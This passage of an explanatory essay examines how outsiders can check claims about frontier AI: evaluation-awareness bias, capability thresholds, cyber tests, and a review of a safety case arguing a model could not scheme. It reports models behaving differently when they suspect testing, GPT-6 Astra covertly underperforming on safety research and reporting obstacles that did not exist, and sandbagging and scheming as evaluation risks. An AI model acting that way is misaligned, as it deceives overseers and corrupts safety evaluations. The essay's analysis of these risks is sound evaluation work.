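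Anthropic's own figure looks much lower but measures something else. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity, and counted only cases where the tools connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for not reporting how, or by how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

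That is the more important number. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability *a* when it suspects a test and *b* when it does not. It suspects a test in a share *s* of test runs and a share *r* of real uses. The test then understates real misbehaviour by

(*s* − *r*) × (*b* − *a*)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs (*s*) and 10% of real uses (*r*), and misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test (*a*) and 5% of the time when it doesn't (*b*). Only *s* comes from AISI's figure; the other three values are assumed. The test would show misbehaviour in about 1.2% of runs, while the real rate would be 4.6%. There would be no bias if the model suspected a test just as often in real use, or if it behaved the same way whether or not it suspected one.

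In earlier tests, every model AISI tried could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real use when asked to, so *r* could easily be lower than *s*. The direction of the bias is less predictable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test itself. Contrary to what most people would expect, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its absolute figures were inaccurate.

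Anthropic accepts that a model's behaviour outside tests is harder to predict when the model often suspects it is being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This mainly affects tests of how a model chooses to behave, but it also affects tests of ability if the model does worse work when it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026), which studies such behaviour, warns that evaluation awareness could hide dangerous capabilities in this way.

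### Covert underperformance

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was oddly bad at helping with safety research. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by AI models, then switched to another model and progressed quickly.

To test whether Astra performed worse on safety research, OpenAI's staff prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. According to OpenAI's November report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden scoring list in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An older model,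 GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of the report, gives the steps that OpenAI took to find the cause:

| Runs that OpenAI left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the reasoning stated an intention to hold back covertly | 4.7 |
| Also those where the reasoning contained any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

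The third row matters most for evaluators, because someone who searched the model's reasoning for a stated decision to underperform would have missed most of the effect. The last row links the effect to ethical doubts but does not prove that the doubts caused it.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release. The company considers excessive caution the simplest explanation but cannot exclude motives that do not appear in the written reasoning. The motive makes little difference when measuring capability. A test of dangerous skills could easily raise ethical doubts too, and if it suffered the same proportional loss, a true success rate of 16% would be measured as 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiment concerned safety research.

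Evaluators have some ways to detect or reverse underperformance. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an AI model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi doubts that a capable model that was hiding something would always mention it in its reasoning. The results for Astra strengthen that doubt.

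Further training works better, at least in experiments. Researchers trained a model to give deliberately wrong answers, and a second team tried to recover its real ability with help from weaker models. The best combination of training methods restored 88% to 99% of the model's full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. But the method requires permission to retrain the model, which an outside evaluator with ten days of ordinary access is unlikely to have. It also requires reliable examples of good work, which may not exist for a task that no model has yet done.

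### Best performance and consistency

Most capability tests measure the best a model can do, which may differ from how well it usually does. Mythos Preview solved both of AISI's simulated networks in the May tests, but it failed 7 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower and 4 of 10 at the other network, according to figures Shah reports.

Even a model that rarely fails may be unreliable when it has to work without supervision. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed five times in a row only 86% of the time. On a job with 20 steps that must all go right, it would have only a 54% chance of finishing.

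Which score to use depends on the claim. If a user can recognise a correct result and throw away the failures, the best performance is a fair measure of danger. If the claim is that a model can replace a skilled worker, or that it always refuses harmful requests, evaluators need to know how often it fails. A company could mislead people with accurate figures by quoting its model's best results as evidence of usefulness and its failures as evidence of safety.

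### How companies change a model's status

Developers usually decide which capability thresholds their own models meet. Their safety policies define these thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities.

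As a precaution, some companies also treat a model as past a threshold without having shown that it is. Anthropic first did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed it, but the model had more knowledge of such weapons than earlier ones, and the company could no longer clearly rule it out. It therefore released Opus 4 with tighter security against theft and stronger filters for weapons-related requests, a package it called AI Safety Level 3.

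A precautionary rule reverses the burden of proof. When evidence is inconclusive, this rule raises a model's risk status, whereas an ordinary rule leaves it unchanged. The precautionary rule accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models.

Hong and colleagues' trial is an unusually relevant check on the decision because Opus 4 was one of the models used. The trial did not show that Anthropic had been wrong, because participants could switch between companies' models, so there is no separate result for Opus 4, and because the interval reaches 2.6, so meaningful help remains possible. It does show how hard it is to rule out such help. If eight weeks of work by 153 people cannot exclude a doubling of success, "cannot rule out" will apply to almost any capable model unless the company first states how large an effect it wants to exclude.

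#### The biology judgements of autumn 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whom someone would need to develop a new one. The company's recent judgements are:

| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | Main reason for the CB-2 judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Yes | No, "with some uncertainty" | Falls short of replacing rare experts |
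| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Treated as yes | No | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | Treated as yes | No | Better results, but persistent failures of judgement |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the company "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. This wording describes how the company will act, which is a weaker claim than saying tests have demonstrated the capability.

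To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams that included specialists to work with the model on difficult scientific projects for 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the time allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

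The feasibility scores support the decision not to apply CB-2. The estimates of time saved are harder to interpret because they are opinions, and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

These decisions determine who can use which model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, so if Anthropic is too cautious, much of the harm falls on ordinary biologists.

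### The argument over vague and movable thresholds

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed its conclusion. The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between two models released seven weeks apart, and outsiders cannot tell whether another such rise would matter.

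Comparing each model only with the last one can miss a large change that builds up through a series of modest steps. Opus 5.5 stayed below CB-2 partly because it was only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, rightly calls this kind of reasoning sensible for a model of similar ability, but a company also needs to compare each model with a fixed standard.

The problem is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Some commitments had also weakened over time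 without clear justification.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company that does more than it promises may score too low, and one that does less may score too high. The benchmark is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so inexperience explains only part of the shortfall.

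Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to its thresholds for novel weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Publishing these changes is better than making them silently, but a company that sets its own threshold can still move it just before a model would cross it.

The threshold for automated research still leaves much room for interpretation. It applies when Anthropic observes AI doubling the pace of its progress or expects it to. In November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that point. A day after the release, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz argues that current models had already met it, citing METR's estimate of a 1.88-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). That estimate was for a newer internal model, so it does not prove him right about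 Mythos 5.2. But the interval includes 2, and under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, being unable to rule out a doubling would have been enough.

The companies reply that a fixed score on a fixed test would be a poor trigger. Models soon reach the top score on a test, and evidence that was reassuring about one generation may not be enough for the next. OpenAI therefore bases its decisions on internal use, experiments and adversarial testing as well as test scores. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that as models improve, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Anthropic says in its filing that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, which is a good reason to act on expectations.

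This reply justifies revising thresholds as knowledge improves, but not leaving open what would count as crossing the current one. Before testing its next model, a company could publicly list the results that would automatically raise the model's status, such as a feasibility score above a stated level from independent graders. It could still raise the status on weaker evidence, but it could no longer see a bad result first and then decide that the result did not count.

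## Four AI claims and what outside review settled

A company's judgement of its own model is easier to trust if outsiders can check it, but how much they can check varies widely. In October 2026 a cryptographer verified an Anthropic claim by writing his own program. Six other reviewers spent three months on Google DeepMind's claim that one of its models could not scheme, and still did not know whether it was true.

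### Where the NIST seeds came from

Much of the encryption on the web uses elliptic curves that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a 160-bit number, called a seed, for each curve. A standard procedure runs the seed through a hash function, which nobody can practically reverse, and uses the result to define the curve. The NSA therefore could not have designed a weak curve and worked backwards to its seed. But it could have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about, and it never explained how it chose the seeds it supplied.

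The best available account was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke about himself and a colleague. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the joke was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023 without leaving a record of the words. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for finding them.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model how the seeds had arisen, without giving hints, and the model found the answer in under half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model guessed that the original programmer had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s, and it wrote a program to look for traces of 34 possible combinations. In several seeds, the top bits of every 32-bit block were zero, which is typical of a generator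 called lrand48.

Anthropic put the probability of that pattern arising by luck at 1 in 5,810. If each of the 34 combinations had the same chance of a lucky match, the chance of at least one would be about 0.6%, so the pattern was a good clue but not proof. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to the starting values, which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

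In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) lists the times and explains how he reproduced the seeds. For the widely used curve P-256, his program starts the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and takes its output 20 bytes at a time. The 1,842nd group is the seed that NIST published.

#### Why the answer was easier to check than to find

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes a single multiplication. Showing that 8,053 has no such pair is harder, because the obvious method is to try dividing it by each of the 24 prime numbers up to 89.

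The seeds posed a much larger version of the first problem. A searcher had to guess what kind of process produced them, which generator the programmer used, how its output became bytes and when it started. People who believed the story about the joke searched among English sentences, and the answer was not there. To check the answer, Valsorda only had to run a known procedure from a known starting value, which for P-256 means producing about 37,000 bytes.

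The match is also far too exact to be a coincidence. The generator accepts 2^32 starting values. Suppose that someone tried all of them with each of the 34 combinations, and looked at the first 10,000 candidates every time. The chance of hitting one particular 160-bit seed by luck would be about

34 × 2^32 × 10,000 / 2^160 ≈ 10^−33

The same explanation reproduces ten published seeds for this family of curves. This evidence is strong enough that it does not matter who found the answer or what they stood to gain. The Anthropic team gave the prize to the Internet Security Research Group, and the amount tripled to $36,864 because it went to charity. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes on that group's behalf that the answer strengthens confidence in web encryption, and readers who distrust both organisations can run the code themselves.

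#### What the check left open

Some details remain unexplained. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* mentions the seed of one rarely used curve, B-163, and the base points of four others, which are separate numbers in the standard. It also describes each published seed as the first candidate to give a valid curve, but Valsorda's results contradict this. For P-256, the 876th candidate was also valid. The NSA published only ten of the 21 valid seeds on his list, and he found no good reason for the omissions.

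The discovery makes a hidden weakness much less likely but does not strictly rule one out. There were about 63 million (roughly 2^26) seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the NSA could have chosen any of those times and any of the first 16 valid candidates, it had about 2^30 seeds to choose from. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness with 2^70 choices, a trillion times as many, and Valsorda concludes that the NSA cannot have used it. With 2^30 choices, the NSA could still have selected for a flaw that affects about one curve in a billion, but outside researchers would have had to miss that flaw for more than 25 years.

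Valsorda checked where the seeds came from but not how the model worked. The evidence that the model needed less than half an hour and no hints is in Anthropic's own records, so readers have to rely more on the company when assessing the model's capability than when assessing the history of the curves.

### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, offered early access to companies that maintain important software. Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

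A security flaw is also easier to check than to find, because the software's developers can test whether it is real. Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because publishing them before developers had fixed them would help attackers. It published cryptographic hashes of many of the withheld findings so that outsiders can later confirm that it had them in April. Until the details come out, outsiders cannot tell from a hash whether the flaw is serious or even real.

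#### What the UK institute tested

AISI had access to the model itself, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In short exercises, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025.

The longer test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

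Shah reports that the newer version AISI tested in May completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would fare against a well-defended target. The tests also did not cover Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws in real software.

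#### What the sceptics got right

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence and finds two causes of confusion. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, whose performance was close to GPT-5.5's. Others used tests on which both models were near the maximum score.

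Epoch AI then considered two skills separately. One is writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of this skill, and found that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

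The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May, 21 organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a large increase in searching would have turned up more flaws even with an older model. To separate the effect of the new model from the effect of more searching, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same budget and the same code.

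Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. He was well placed to judge its value to curl, but the earlier searches may have left few flaws for any model to find. His experience is good evidence that earlier tools were already strong, but much weaker evidence about what Mythos Preview could find in neglected software.

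Epoch AI judged that the model was a large advance in writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered. This supports much of Anthropic's claim, but it also shows that critics were right to ask what exactly had improved.

### The models that disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released a modestly better model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Mythos 5 or its sister model, Fable 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad (Kahn, 2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

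The decision to restrict the models and the decision to release them both changed their status, so each should have had a published criterion:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason made public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using both models | National security, according to Anthropic's description of the order |
| 26 June | The government lets selected government organisations use Mythos 5 | "Significant progress" in talks with Anthropic |
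| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls | An evaluation of "diversion risks" |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores global access to Fable 5 | The controls have ended |

The government did not make the June order public, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relied on Anthropic's account of it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a restricted product reaches someone who should not have it. Lutnick did not say how large the risk was, what level would be acceptable or what evidence had changed.

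Anthropic had meanwhile added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified. If these safeguards were the reason for the reversal, the models were as capable as before but harder to misuse. The talks between the company and the government could also have led to the reversal for reasons unrelated to safety. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce", a phrase that fits a negotiation better than a technical review.

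Neither decision is therefore much evidence about what the models could do. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* and news outlets recorded when the status changed, but outsiders do not know what would make the government restrict a model again. With the asteroid network's 1% threshold, by contrast, everyone knew in advance what would trigger a warning and what would lead to its withdrawal.

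There may have been an emergency in June that justified acting before explaining. Keeping the weakness itself secret until Anthropic fixed it would also have been reasonable. But after 30 June the government could at least have published the kind of finding that led to the order and the test that the new safeguards passed.

### An espionage campaign that outsiders could not examine

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and had high confidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. It said they had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation.

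Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can look for in their own records. Anthropic did not name the victims either, so outsiders had almost nothing to compare its account with.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The company was right to correct the mistake openly, but readers depended on it to find such errors because they had no logs to check themselves.

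The estimate of 80% to 90% is especially hard to evaluate because it depends on what Anthropic counted. Counting commands, hours or decisions could give quite different percentages for the same attack. For example, a person who chose the target and approved each major step might have issued very few of the commands but made most of the important decisions.

Anthropic's motives do not settle the matter. It probably did not invent the story, because admitting that spies had used its product was embarrassing. But it could also benefit if people thought its models were powerful, so it might have overstated how independently the AI worked.

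AISI's tests the following spring offer some indirect support. Opus 4.6 got halfway through a 32-step attack on average, and Mythos Preview sometimes finished it, which makes it more plausible that AI could have done much of the technical work. But both models came out after the campaign, and testing them cannot confirm who used an older model, against whom, or with what success. The victims and the authorities that Anthropic notified have records that could confirm those details. Even a short statement from one of them confirming the dates and general method would be stronger evidence than more tests of newer models.

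### A claim that a model could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

The argument had two steps:

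1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of at least one of these abilities, according to tests on substitute tasks.

If both steps are right, the conclusion follows. How much safety comes from relying on two abilities depends on whether the tests could have missed both for the same reason. Suppose the tests left a 20% chance that the model had each ability. If the two chances were independent, the chance that it had both would be only 4%. But a model that deliberately did badly on the tests could have hidden both at once, and then the chance could be as high as 20%.

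The first step might be wrong as well. If there were a 10% chance of that, the chance that the whole argument failed would be

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 13.6%, or 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%

More tests of stealth and awareness could not bring the figure below 10%, so it matters that reviewers examined the reasoning as well as the test scores.

#### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

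Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view. They then checked the logic of every step and looked for "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. They also worked out independently how a model inside the company could cause serious harm, and wrote three counter-cases against the most important parts of the argument. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's natural wish to show that it was safe.

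#### The gaps they found

Several parts of DeepMind's claim were unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory that staff might connect to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

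The reviewers found the first step of DeepMind's argument poorly supported. This step held that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. In July 2024, however, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. The damage required no stealth because the update went through a channel with wide access.

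The reviewers' second example is weaker because it falls below their own threshold of $1 billion. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. Both examples were also accidents. They show that great harm does not require stealth, but a model would still have to get a destructive change past any checks its developer used.

For the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested, and DeepMind had not shown that the model was making a full effort.

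Some of these demands are very strict. The reviewers count it as a gap that DeepMind did not prove the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, but nobody can yet prove this for any advanced model. They also applied the standard for a high-risk deployment to a document that may have been only research. They established that the published argument was not strong enough to rule out scheming. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme, and the steps they describe did not include new tests of the model. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its reasoning and tests, which made the review possible.

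#### How they would run the next review

Most of the recommendations from Barrett and colleagues concern what a reviewer should obtain before assessing any evidence:

- the decision that the safety case is meant to support
- exact definitions of the harm, the system and the setting
- how long the conclusion will remain valid, and what would end it
- the developer's own analysis of the risks
- the parts of the argument that the developer considers weakest

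They advise reviewers to make their own list of risks before they see the developer's, because reading the developer's first would influence what they look for. If a developer has to keep some evidence secret, it should at least say that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. Trusted reviewers could then examine it under controlled access.

They also recommend more contact with the developer. With a quick exchange of questions, they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing definitions, instead of spending weeks filling the gaps themselves. Even so, one round took about four person-months. Anthropic released two models seven weeks apart in autumn 2026, so a three-month review that starts when a model is finished could easily end after its successor is on sale. Reviewers would have to start during development, or review the parts of the argument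 that stay the same between models.

### Artefacts, access and evidence

| Claim | What outsiders could examine | What they could not examine | What they settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the seeds | The seeds, the starting times and the code | Records of how the model found the answer | Where the seeds came from |
| Mythos's cyber skills | The model, for AISI and selected companies; public test results | Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported | The model could attack weakly defended networks and was unusually good at writing exploits |
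| Espionage campaign | Anthropic's written account | Anthropic's logs and the victims' records | Very little |
| Inability to scheme | The written argument and the tests | Details of the system and any unpublished risk analysis | The argument had gaps; whether the model could scheme stayed open |

Valsorda needed only the starting times, not access to Claude. AISI had access to Mythos Preview, but this did not let it check thousands of flaws that Anthropic was keeping secret. Access to a model helps reviewers check claims about what the model can do, but to check a claim about something that has already happened, they need the records, which often belong to the claimant.

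A claimant can make some of these claims easier to check without publishing anything dangerous. Anthropic could have shown its logs of the espionage campaign to an independent investigator, who would have published a verdict on the main figures. No similar step would settle DeepMind's claim, because no single record proves that an ability is absent. Better access would still let reviewers search more of the places where the ability might be hidden.

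Anthropic's correct answer about the seeds is only a small reason to trust it more about the espionage campaign. Anthropic knew that anyone could test its answer about the seeds within hours, so it had a strong reason to make sure the answer was correct. It did not face the same pressure over the percentage of an attack that AI had carried out.

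## Keeping score on predictions about AI

Anyone can check a prediction about AI by waiting, without access to a model or a company's logs, as long as the prediction is precise enough to be proved wrong. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Dario Amodei's January 2025 prediction that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", alongside forecasts from other heads of AI companies. Amodei didn't specify how to measure this, so in 2028 his supporters and his critics could both claim to be right.

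A prediction that others can score has four parts:

- a named measure, such as the best result by any AI model on a particular test
- a date
- a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what evidence will settle the question
- a judge other than the predictor

The hardest part of a forecasting question to write is the resolution rule, which determines whether a prediction came true. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says this did not count because the models were already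 on the market. The institute was right to apply its rule as written, since a judge who bends a rule after the event can favour either side. But the question was too narrow for anyone who mainly wanted to know whether governments would intervene.

### The Brier score

Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

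Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. These are seven famous mathematical problems, and people had solved only one. AI solved another in September, so the forecast's squared error was (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90. If AI had failed, the error would have been 0.0025. A 50% forecast would have had an error of 0.25 either way.

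The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster knows this. Saying 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% gives 0.30 and saying 50% gives 0.25, which are both worse because lower scores are better.

A single bad score is weak evidence of poor judgement, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many questions. For example, one forecaster might give each event in a series a 70% chance while another gives each 60%. If one of them is right, a judge needs about 240 independent questions to identify which, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever it is.

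### What forecasters expected in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. They were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. By 2025, 38 of their 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

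| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the size of their error is harder to judge because the outcomes determined which probabilities went into the table. If each figure is the chance of AI doing at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average that low by luck about 0.1% and 4% of the time, respectively. They were not independent,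 since a better language model tends to improve all four results at once, so the evidence against both groups is weaker.

The forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

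Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple baselines that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend baseline.

### The virology test

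In 2025 the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of whether AI might make a human-caused epidemic more likely. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

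Most of the experts did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in the spring of 2025, at least five years earlier.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems and was written with the help of 57 virologists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that matched their expertise.

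Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical work. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices were known, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. They expected 12% of the participants without AI to complete the three core tasks, but only 7% did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help.

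These results make the 1.5% figure harder to use. AI has met the condition the experts attached to it, but a high score on the test poorly predicted how much a novice could do in a laboratory, at least with the models of mid-2025. An expert who had assumed otherwise should now infer a smaller increase in risk from the test result alone.

### A panel that answers every month

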